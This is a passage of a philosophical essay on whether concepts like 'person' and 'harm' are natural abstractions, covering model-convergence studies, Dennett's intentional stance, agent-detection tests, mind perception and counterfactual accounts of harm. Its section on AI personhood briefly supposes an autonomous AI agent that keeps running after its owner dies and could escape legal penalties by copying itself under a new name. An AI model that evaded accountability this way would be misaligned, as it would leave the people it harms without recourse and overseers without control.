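With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million, and the overlap between an image model's ten nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more to choose from, the two models may make different but sensible choices. Given a picture of a car, for example, the image model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

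Pairs of image models, and pairs of language models, still agreed somewhat in a larger pool, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between images and text was also stable when the list of neighbors always included the closest 1% of the pool. Longer captions helped, but with little gain beyond 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the members differently. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement at least partly to the fact that an item's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger pool. That seems compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion, since fine distinctions would show up at short distances.

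### Other reasons for models to be alike

Some similarity between models doesn't come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained versions of them with random connections. Training made the models less alike, lowering their average CKA similarity from 0.864 to 0.612. The raw CKA scores may be inflated, but a measure based on shared neighbors also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435.

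Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity to the transformer design that all the models share. Every model also received the same text, and even a random network presumably responds in similar ways to similar text. This seriously weakens the case for treating a high score between two language models as evidence that they have discovered the same facts. The problem is smaller when pictures are compared with captions, because the two have no pixels or words in common.

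The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), though the reverse was true in mathematics. If the models were alike because they represented reality correctly, we would expect them to be most alike on the problems they get right.

Models may also agree because people chose the data used to train them. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on LessWrong, makes this argument, pointing out that even very diverse data comes from instruments that people designed and aimed at things they found interesting. Adding satellite images and medical scans to photographs broadens the data but doesn't remove the influence of these choices.

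Models of matter offer a partial check because they don't have to learn from human writing. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal picture of matter* reports that MIT researchers compared 59 scientific models and found similar representations of molecules, materials and proteins. Some of the models receive molecules as strings of code and others as the positions of atoms. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a similar result for seven models of how atoms interact.

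These results support convergence among learners that predict the physical world, though people still chose the data. They provide little evidence about learners that predict agents or live among them, because a model of atoms does not need a concept of a person. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly begun to look for convergence in models that predict the results of actions.

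### Are human categories the most compact ones?

The case for natural abstractions relies heavily on compression, so it matters whether human categories are efficient. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated how good an example of a category an everyday item was, such as a chair as an example of furniture. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Shani and colleagues automatically grouped each model's representations of the items and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55.

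The models matched people less well within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. For most of the models, the correlation between such typicality ratings and the closeness of each item's representation to its category's was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues then scored how well a set of categories trades compression against detail. The score is the sum of two costs, and lower is better:

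L = I(X; C) + D

The first quantity to minimize, I(X; C), is the number of bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. With eight items, this is 0 bits for a single category, 1 bit for two categories of four, and 3 bits for eight separate categories. The second, D, is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the center of its category. A single category minimizes I(X; C) but makes D large, because it groups items that are far apart.

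Shani and colleagues found that the models' own groups scored better than the human categories at every number of groups they tried. They suggest that people accept less compact categories because the extra detail helps with flexible reasoning.

The comparison favored the grouping method over human categories, however, because the method works by making the distances in D small, and those distances come from the model's own representations. If a model places "penguin" closer to "seal" than to "robin", then grouping penguins with birds counts as inefficient. The result shows that human categories aren't the tightest groups in a language model's representations, but they might still be an excellent summary of the world. The scores also had no significant correlation with the models' results on a broad test of knowledge.

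A category can also be efficient for one purpose and not for another. Poisonous mushrooms are a mixed group, and some look more like edible species than like each other, but "poisonous" is a very useful category for someone deciding what to eat. Shani and colleagues had no separate outcome for the categories to predict, so they used similarity within each category instead. Harm would probably do badly by that standard, since a broken leg and a stolen pension have little in common. It could do much better at predicting complaints and retaliation, which the study did not test.

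### What this means for a single abstract concept

All the similarity scores are averages over many inputs. If ten of the 1,024 Wikipedia captions were about consent, they would contribute less than 1% of the average, so two models could disagree completely about them with little effect on the score. Even if two models both grouped medical consent forms together, they might still differ over which patients were really willing, and most disputes about consent are of this kind.

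Pictures also carry little information about abstract concepts. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how an image could convey a belief in freedom of speech, and that models cannot converge on information that one of them never receives. A photograph of a surgeon at work looks the same whether or not the patient agreed to the operation. If image and language models represented consent differently, this would therefore be only weak evidence that consent is not a natural abstraction, and any similarity might come from visual cues such as clipboards and hospital beds.

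Even two language models that respond to the same cases may represent different things. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a dog is present, but a horse in bad light sometimes triggers it. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent dogs and badly lit horses and always be right. We cannot tell which from correlations alone. Landau and Keren think that how the rest of the system uses the state also matters.

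Usama and Chang's experiments show why we need to test separately whether models use the information they share. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from one model's internal states, whether that model would answer a problem correctly. On other models, the classifier was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% it could get by always guessing the more common outcome. The models shared some information about correctness, but removing it changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of their answers, depending on the test, so they apparently made little use of it.

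A better test for consent would use pairs of cases with the same words and signature, where only one signer was willing and events before or after the signing show the difference. Researchers could check whether different models group the cases by willingness or by paperwork. They could then alter the internal state that seems to track willingness and see whether the model changes its predictions about what the signer will do next.

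## Would any good predictor need the concept of a person?

A predictor could in principle work out what the signer of a contract will do next by simulating the signer's body atom by atom, but reasoning from what the signer believes and wants takes far less computation. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) called this second approach the intentional stance. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given what it has had a chance to learn, and expects it to act accordingly. The two other strategies are the physical stance, which applies the laws of physics to the thing's materials, and the design stance, which assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring.

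If every good predictor has to take the intentional stance toward people, then the concept of a person, or something close to it, is a strong candidate for a natural abstraction.

### The Martian and the stockbroker

Dennett imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who knows physics perfectly. Mrs. Gardner answers the phone, and her replies show that the caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking that saves the car from a crash five miles away. The human's correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian, because the human made it without knowing about the near miss.

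Another philosopher, Robert Nozick, raised the Martians as an objection. If they could predict everything we do from physics alone, then perhaps people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with limited minds. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker phone in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have dialed with a different finger, or another broker could have made the call, and the market would have reacted the same way. In the notation used earlier, X is the physical detail of the call, Y is what the market does next, and the summary f(X) is just "an order for 500 shares".

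A Martian with unlimited computing power could still correctly predict the result of every possible set of finger movements without generalizing across them. This matters little for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about learners with limited resources. Dennett's second reply does not depend on such limits. Martians who make bets and exchange theories must already think of themselves and each other as having beliefs and desires, so they have the concept even if they fail to apply it to us. This reply works only for learners that live among agents.

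Another objection is that the intentional stance fits anything. A lectern, for example, behaves as it would if it believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. Dennett answers that treating the lectern this way adds no predictive power, because we already knew what it would do and chose its beliefs to match.

### When is a pattern real?

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a general test, that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. His example is a picture 90 dots wide and 10 dots high, with alternating black and white bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and then listing the exceptions is usually shorter. By the entropy formula, the exceptions need about 73 bits if a random 1% of the dots are the wrong color and about 730 bits if 25% are. If half are wrong,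 the exceptions need the full 900 bits, so there is no pattern left.

A more ambitious example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbors are on. It is on at the next step if exactly three are, and off in all other cases. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid, yet an engineer could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of moving patterns of cells, perhaps using trillions of cells. An observer who recognized the machine could stop tracking cells and ask what a good chess player would do next. The answer would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine, but finding it would take vastly less effort. Dennett thinks we reduce the effort just as much when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at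 him. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, argues that human learning in general can be understood as extracting such patterns from sensory data.

Some philosophers doubt that the pattern will last or that it is really there. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern and make talk of beliefs obsolete. Dennett accepted that this could happen, but thought a description of every neuron would be too cumbersome to replace the simpler description in terms of beliefs. He also considered an objection Richard Rorty might make, that the success of belief talk is only agreement among people who share the same system. Dennett replied that agreement alone doesn't explain the success, because astrologers also share a system and nobody has got rich by betting on its predictions.

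This is a strong case that capable learners will converge on a concept, but the concept a predictor needs is that of an agent, which is broader than that of a person. An agent is something whose behavior depends on what it wants and believes. Dennett takes the intentional stance toward clams, chess computers and, only half seriously, thermostats.

Even if learners converge on the concept of an agent, they may never agree about what a particular agent wants. Dennett describes two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman, Ella, differently. Both have good records of predicting her, and both dismiss their mistakes as noise. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones does not. Even if she does, Dennett doesn't think Brown's interpretation has to be the true one, since Jones may do better on other occasions. The natural latents theorem doesn't rule out this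 kind of disagreement, because it assumes that both observers assign the same probabilities to what she will do.

### An experiment to find agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned a similar idea into a formal test. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

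Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. The same happens if the experimenter leaves the cheese alone and changes the ice so that p is 0.25.

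The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is after by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it must have cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a series of such experiments correctly identifies every decision and goal in a system, and which agent each belongs to. One assumption is that agents always respond in the best possible way, but real people and mice do not.

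Now put a thermostat and a person in charge of the same heater, and rewire the heater so that it cools the room.

| In charge of the heater | Response to a cold room before the change | Response after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Switches the heater on | Switches the heater on, and the room gets colder |
| Person | Switches the heater on | Leaves the heater off, once they know |
| Thermostat together with its designers | Switches the heater on | The designers build a different thermostat |

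The person is an agent by this test and the thermostat is not, but the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI systems that learn by trial and error. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished system usually does not, because its way of responding no longer changes. Today's language models may be an exception, because a model with fixed weights can stop using a command after reading that it now deletes files instead of saving them.

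The test's result depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position looks like its goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the test can give opposite answers for two versions of essentially the same causal model. It proposes a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no test, based on how well assuming the system has a goal predicts its behavior.

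A more serious problem for the concept of a person is that the procedure assigns all the decisions of a human and a robot assistant to a single agent when the two have exactly the same goal. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it. Two parents may want exactly the same things for their child, but they are still two people. We count people partly by their bodies and histories, which the procedure ignores.

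### Agency and experience

Neither the intentional stance nor the formal test requires an agent to feel anything. Theriault and Young (2014) observe that the stance suggests something either has a mind or does not, whereas psychologists have found that people think about minds along two dimensions.

Much of the evidence comes from an online survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Respondents compared 13 characters: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, the respondent, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and a robot called Kismet. Each respondent chose one question, such as which character is more able to feel pain or which is more able to make plans, and answered it for all 78 pairs. The researchers analyzed 2,399 completed surveys, which together covered 18 mental capacities and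 six personal judgments, including which character the respondent would find it more painful to harm.

Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation in respondents' ratings of mental capacities. The first, experience, includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The second, agency, includes self-control, morality, memory and planning. Respondents thought God had a lot of agency but little experience.

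The two dimensions were related to different moral judgments. How much a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with its agency (0.82) than with its experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character had a correlation of 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues connect this with Aristotle's distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them.

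However, these correlations come from only 13 characters. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for 8%, and some capacities, including thought and consciousness, fit both about equally well. A single scale from less mind to more would therefore account for most of the variation in the capacity ratings, though it would not explain why people punish some beings and protect others. The respondents were mostly white and Christian, and they were rating how minds seem to them.

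The direction of influence is unclear too. Republicans rated the fetus higher in agency than Democrats did, and one guess is that believing a fetus has rights leads people to see more of a mind in it. The difference may also be due to chance, since Gray and colleagues made 234 such comparisons between groups and found 23 statistically significant, where about 12 would be expected by chance.

A predictor would clearly need the concept of agency. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) cites many studies in which people attributed more mind to God or to other people when they wanted control and predictability. A predictor also needs variables like hunger and fear, because they explain why an animal searches for food or runs away. But these variables predict its behavior equally well whether or not the animal feels anything. A predictor may therefore be able to leave out the part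 of experience that matters most morally, unless it has to predict people who care about that part.

### A word for the courtroom

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke thought we use the word "person" to hold someone accountable for what they did, rather than to predict what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* quotes his description of "person" as a "Forensick Term appropriating Actions and their Merit". It applies only to intelligent agents who are capable of a law and of happiness and misery. These conditions include agency and experience, but being capable of a law is an additional requirement.

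Knowing that someone can be held accountable can help predict what they will do. Persons know they will exist later, so they plan with future punishments and rewards in mind. A driver slows down near a speed camera to avoid a fine that would arrive weeks later.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) goes further and denies that personhood is a natural kind to be discovered. It describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community attaches to something it can identify and reach. The community can grant some parts of the bundle without others, just as it can let someone use land but not sell it. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, which is useful if the owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, in a law that recognizes it as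 an ancestor of the local Māori people. Neither arrangement depends on a belief that the ship or the river is conscious.

This is also their argument against basing personhood on a single property. A river cannot reason or give informed consent to a dam, so rationality does not explain its status. Consciousness does not explain every case either. A family that has spent decades talking to an AI trained on their late matriarch's diaries and messages might feel obliged to protect it from deletion, even if they were sure that deletion would not hurt it.

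One could reply that the law only treats ships and rivers as if they were persons, and that moral personhood is a separate matter. Leibo and colleagues think that communities confer both, legal personhood through explicit rules and moral personhood through unwritten ones. On this view, it is hard to see how an enslaved man could have been a person all along in a society that denied it. They answer that we can criticize one set of norms from the standpoint of another, or point to the damage those norms do. This explains how people could argue against slavery, but not what would have made them right. As pragmatists, Leibo and colleagues see no need for a further answer, but many opponents of slavery would have wanted one.

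### Four hard cases

If the bundle divides, some actual cases should have some of its parts without the others. The entries in this table are rough judgments rather than survey results, because Gray and colleagues asked about a baby and a robot but not about a corporation or an octopus.

| | Goals that help predict it | Capacity to feel | Responsible for its acts | Others have duties to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
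| Corporation | Yes | No, only its members can feel | Yes | Yes |
| Infant | A few | Yes | No | Yes |
| Octopus | Yes | Probably | No | Disputed |
| AI agent | Yes | Disputed | Usually its owner is | Disputed |

A corporation easily passes the test for agents, since it will change its prices if its customers become more sensitive to them. It can also own property and be a defendant. An infant has almost none of a corporation's responsibilities and much stronger claims to protection. The intentional stance works well for an octopus, but holding one accountable makes no sense.

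The AI agent is the least settled case. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. They suggest the law could register such agents as persons with responsibilities and seize their funds when they do damage, without giving them a vote or deciding whether they are conscious. This would work only if an agent could not escape the penalty by copying itself under a new name.

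For ordinary adults, the answer in all four columns is yes. In a village of such people, "person" is a very efficient summary, because anyone who learns that a stranger is a person can infer all four answers. Condensation theory gives a similar result, since a separate notebook is worth having when it helps answer several questions. But a learner that met corporations, infants, octopuses and AI agents as often as adults would probably do better with several narrower concepts. Whether "person" is a natural abstraction may therefore depend on which beings a learner meets.

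### Does moral status help with prediction?

Let A be a being's agency, E its experience, S its moral status, and Y whatever the learner wants to predict. Status adds information if

P(Y | A, E, S) ≠ P(Y | A, E)

Medieval courts could declare a man an outlaw. Leibo and colleagues explain that this took away his legal protection and allowed private individuals to punish him. The sentence does not change his ability to plan or to suffer. Knowing that he is an outlaw doesn't help predict whether he will eat when he is hungry, but it helps a great deal in predicting whether his neighbors will rob him. It also helps predict his own behavior, since he will probably hide.

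A scientist can ignore the Whanganui River's legal status when forecasting next week's water level, but not when forecasting the level in 30 years. A company that wants to build a dam there can't ignore it either.

A predictor that knew what every neighbor believed would not need S, because the sentence affects the outlaw only through people who have heard about it. But his status is a much shorter description than a list of all their beliefs, just as "an order for 500 shares" is shorter than a list of finger movements. His status may also come close to being a natural latent, because an observer could work it out from how any well-informed neighbor treats him, and it largely explains why they all treat him the same way.

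However, this is the status that people recognize, whereas moral status is about what they ought to respect. Suppose the outlaw deserved protection, but nobody in the village thought so. Knowing that he deserved it would not help predict what happened to him there. Likewise, a kidnapper needs to know only whom people treat as a person to choose a victim whose family will pay. A learner that lives in a society, or studies one, therefore has good reason to track whom people treat as a person, but prediction alone gives it much less reason to ask whom they should.

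## Is harm a feature of the world or of the comparison we choose?

Two observers who agree on who counts as a person can still disagree about what harms a person. People use "harm" to mean at least three things, some much easier to detect than others.

Damage impairs a body or one of its functions, as when a leg breaks or caterpillars strip a rose bush. A setback to interests leaves someone worse off in a way that matters to them, and it can happen without bodily damage, as when a thief empties a pension fund. A wrongful injury violates someone's rights. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* quotes the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that one person wrongs another when his indefensible conduct violates the other's right.

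| Event | Damage | Setback | Violation of a right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shark bites a swimmer | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thief empties a pension fund | No | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger naps in an absent owner's bed and leaves no trace | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A surgeon removes a tumor with the patient's consent | Yes, for a while | No | No |

An observer without moral concerns could detect damage fairly easily, because an injured animal moves, feeds and heals differently from a healthy one. It could detect many setbacks by watching what people try to get and protect. It would have more trouble with the nap, because it could not infer whether the stranger's conduct was indefensible from the fact that owners resent such visitors and courts fine them. It could learn those facts just as it could learn that a man's neighbors treat him as an outlaw.

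### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely discussed definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if they would be better off in the closest possible world (the one most like ours) where it doesn't occur. Suppose a thief steals life-saving medicine on its way to a dying patient who never hears about it. On this account, the theft harms the patient because they would have been better off if the medicine had arrived. A before-and-after comparison wouldn't reveal this harm, because the patient is no worse off than before the theft.

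But the account gives strange results when one cause pre-empts another. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. The cannonball did not harm him either, since he was already dead.

The other main problem is distinguishing harm from a failure to benefit. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him. The account also implies that anyone with a spare $10 harms every stranger they pass without giving it to them. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem suggests distinguishing between there being a harm and someone having done harm, which might mean that Batman hasn't done harm even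 if there was a harm to Robin. *Doing Harm*, by Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, raises three sets of problems for this suggestion.

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Bradley concluded that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved ones. He set a high standard for definitions, which, according to Rabenberg's *Harm*, had to fit the clear cases, allow for different sorts of beings, and not presuppose that harming is wrong. He also rejected definitions that avoid comparison and call states such as pain harmful in themselves. He thought these were really claims about well-being, and philosophers disagree about what well-being consists of.

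*Harm as negative prudential value* replies that Bradley gave up on such definitions too early, and that it is hard to see how moral theory could do without the concept of harm. It proposes that to be harmed is to undergo something bad from one's own point of view. This would explain why the heart attack harms Batman whatever the cannonball was about to do. The definition covers mice, which try not to be eaten, and a vegan who unknowingly enjoys a meal containing animal products, but not toasters, which can only be damaged. It is less clear how the definition avoids implying that Batman harms Robin if Robin badly wants the clubs.

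If "harm" is a jumble, as Bradley argues, the natural abstraction hypothesis could still hold for related concepts. A learner that doesn't study human language may never form the exact category "harm", but it could form the better-defined concepts that Bradley wanted to use instead. Damage is a good candidate for one of them.

### A default action

The counterfactual account leaves it unclear what would "otherwise" have happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make this explicit by comparing the action someone took with a chosen default action. If the actual outcome was y, its harm is

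h = Σ P(y\* | what happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here U measures how well off the person is, and the sum runs over each outcome y\* that the default action might have produced. Harm is the expected amount by which the actual outcome falls short of the default one. The max sets cases where the default would have been worse to zero, so benefits cannot cancel out harms.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 leaves no one worse off than the default, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the people Treatment 2 kills would have survived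 untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Survival rates alone would not show this difference. If 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated ones survive, the treatment could be killing anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients who would have lived without it. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) explain in *Counterfactual Harm* that a trial shows how each group does, but nobody can observe how the same patient would have done in both groups. Two learners could therefore agree about every survival rate and still disagree about harm. To settle this, they would need to know how the treatment works, perhaps from autopsies that distinguish poisoning from disease.

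Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by ignoring some of an action's effects. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have. They ask what would have happened if Alice had not robbed Bob and Eve had still taken nothing. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

However, leaving out effects in this way is not always right. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The two stories have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the first and include it in the second, because Alice shot Bob in order to spare him the torture. An observer who knew only the causal structure could not tell which calculation to use.

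### A default outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

Their test for causation allows some facts to stay as they actually were, such as the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman. If we keep that fact and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. It also harmed him if the default is being alive. Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs if Robin's default is to have none. If Robin were his caddy and had received a new set every season, the default would be to receive the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them.

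*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, applies their approach to the two treatments. It takes a cured patient as the default and compares each treatment with every alternative, assuming that the options' effects are independent. On Treatment 1, 20% of patients die. Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, even if the disease would have killed the patient anyway, so it harms 20%. The table adds a figure for treating nobody, calculated in the same way.

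| Option | Patients who survive | Harmed, if the default is no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | Harmed, if the default is a cure (Beckers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. This is true, but Richens and colleagues don't recommend minimizing harm alone. They subtract a multiple of the harm from the patient's expected well-being, which here is the survival rate. Treating nobody would score higher than Treatment 2 only if that multiple were greater than three, and it would never score higher than Treatment 1.

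Richens and colleagues give their own counterexample. A soldier is drowning while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the soldier dies. On the causal definition, the officer harmed him, because a rescue would have worked if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. But the soldier was going to die whatever the officer did.

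### Who sets the default?

Suppose a doctor withholds a pill, Treatment 1, from a patient who then dies. If the default is doing nothing, the harm is 0 because the doctor followed the default. If the default is giving the pill, the harm is 0.6, the probability that the pill would have cured the patient. Under this second default, the expected harm before anyone knows whether the patient will die is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, where 0.5 is the probability that an untreated patient dies.

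Richens and colleagues would choose treatment as the default for a doctor whose guidelines require it, and doing nothing as the default for a bystander with no duty of care. Yet if each had the pill and didn't give it, the patient's body would be in the same condition either way.

It is hard to get the default from the physical world. If the default is always the absence of action, a driver who sits still while the car rolls into a crowd harms nobody. If the default is instead the closest possible world in which the bystander doesn't withhold the pill, he presumably hands it over in that world, so by withholding it he harmed the patient just as the doctor did.

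The baseline could also come from the person's own past, as it does in *What it means for an event to harm*. Beckers and colleagues give an example in which this changes which treatment is more harmful. A drug keeps a patient stable at a well-being of 0.5, while surgery restores full health, at 1, but might kill the patient. Suppose the risk of death is 10%. Measured against full health, the drug does 0.5 of harm and the surgery an expected 0.1. If the patient has taken the drug for years and is used to this condition, 0.5 becomes a reasonable default. The drug then does no harm, and the surgery does an expected 0.05.

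Social norms set the default in many everyday cases. According to Beckers and colleagues, not leaving a tip harms a waiter in the United States, but not in European countries where waiters don't expect one. The action and its financial effect on the waiter are the same in both places. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage of their definition because it shows what people disagree about. People who argue about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may agree about all the consequences and differ only over the default.

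As norms change, doctors can also end up back at the option they started with. Sawant and Stensrud imagine three options for tuberculosis and compare each new one with the existing standard of care.

| Comparison | Patients who do worse on the new option |
|---|---|
| Strong antibiotics instead of no treatment | 33% to 50% |
| Weak antibiotics instead of strong ones | 33% to 50% |
| Weak antibiotics instead of no treatment | 67% to 83% |

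Each switch is at least as likely to help a patient as to hurt one, but together the switches leave most patients worse off than if doctors had never treated anyone. The ranges reflect what the trials do not settle. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, which cannot produce circles. By that measure, however, Treatments 1 and 2 are equally good, so it does not show the difference doctors care about.

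The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that facts about harm are only comparisons between alternatives. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard view that some acts are harmful without qualification. The cases of the doctor and the bystander seem to support Norcross, at least for setbacks. Facts about the world determine what would have happened under each default, but not which default to use. A learner that predicts people's behavior can find out which default they use, since waiters and customers reveal what they expect. Without studying people, it would have no reason to prefer the American default to the European one.

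### Harm as impaired function

The best candidate for a default that doesn't depend on convention is the normal working of a living thing. Hacker-Wright (2012), in *Ethical Naturalism and the Constitution of Agency*, borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Thompson in which a hydrogen bomb turns a rose and a stretch of asphalt into the same kind of vapor. The rose was partway through a process whose next steps might have been to open a bud or set seed, whereas nothing was supposed to happen next in the asphalt. On this account, harm interferes with the processes by which an organism of a given kind lives.

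The default is therefore the species' characteristic way of life, not the statistical average. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head is unusual, but the patch apparently plays no part in how blue tits live, so its absence is not a defect. A cat with a hole in its throat does have a defect, because the milk it laps up runs out before reaching its stomach.

An alien biologist could probably learn this default without knowing any human customs. It would see that hearts pump blood and that animals die soon after their hearts fail. Injury also came close to being a natural latent in the earlier example, because a limp and a scan both reveal it.

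However, Hacker-Wright describes the standard as an interpretation of the facts in light of a form of life, not something observation alone supplies. He acknowledges that many philosophers think such views conflict with modern biology. A biologist might instead define function by natural selection, so that the heart's function is whatever effect caused hearts to spread. That makes the standard more objective, but selection favors reproduction even when it damages an animal's health.

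The account is also more informative about being harmed than about harming. The patient who needed the pill suffers impaired function no matter who is nearby. To conclude that the doctor harmed him and the bystander did not, we still need to know whose job it was to help.

Detecting impaired function also wouldn't make an observer care about it. Two critics of this kind of ethics, David Copp and David Sobel, suggest that even a human could accept that he is defective and not care. Hacker-Wright replies that people can't be neutral about their own capacity to act, because they have to see it as normal for their kind in order to act at all. That reply may work for a human thinking about humans, but not for an alien studying them, whose own capacity to act isn't at issue.

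### Death, offense and surgery

Death is the clearest case of harm on this account, since it ends all of an organism's vital processes. It is harder to explain as a harm by comparing welfare over time, because nobody is left afterwards to be worse off. But the vital-process account may count too many deaths as harmful. *Harm as negative prudential value* argues that death may not harm a terminally ill person who wants to die, although it ends the same processes. The account may also count too few, since Pacific salmon normally die soon after they spawn. If that is the characteristic life of a salmon, it is hard to say that death impairs it.

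On the functional account, offense usually does not count as harm. An insult leaves the heart and lungs working, and becomes harmful only if the distress is bad enough to interfere with sleeping, eating or acting. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi ask in *Needs, harms, and liberalism* how to restrict the meaning of harm enough to protect basic liberties such as free speech without leaving out real harms. The functional account is restrictive enough, and would not broaden as everyday use of the word does, but it leaves out real harms. Richens and colleagues mention a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief. The thief has surely harmed him, even though his body works perfectly and he is still rich.

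Surgery is harder to classify. Cutting through muscle impairs it for weeks, but removing an inflamed appendix protects the rest of the body, so on this account the incision can count as damage and the operation as a benefit overall. This works less well for a vasectomy, which stops part of a healthy body from functioning. Few people would say a surgeon harms a man who asks for one, but most would say so if the surgeon sterilized him by force.

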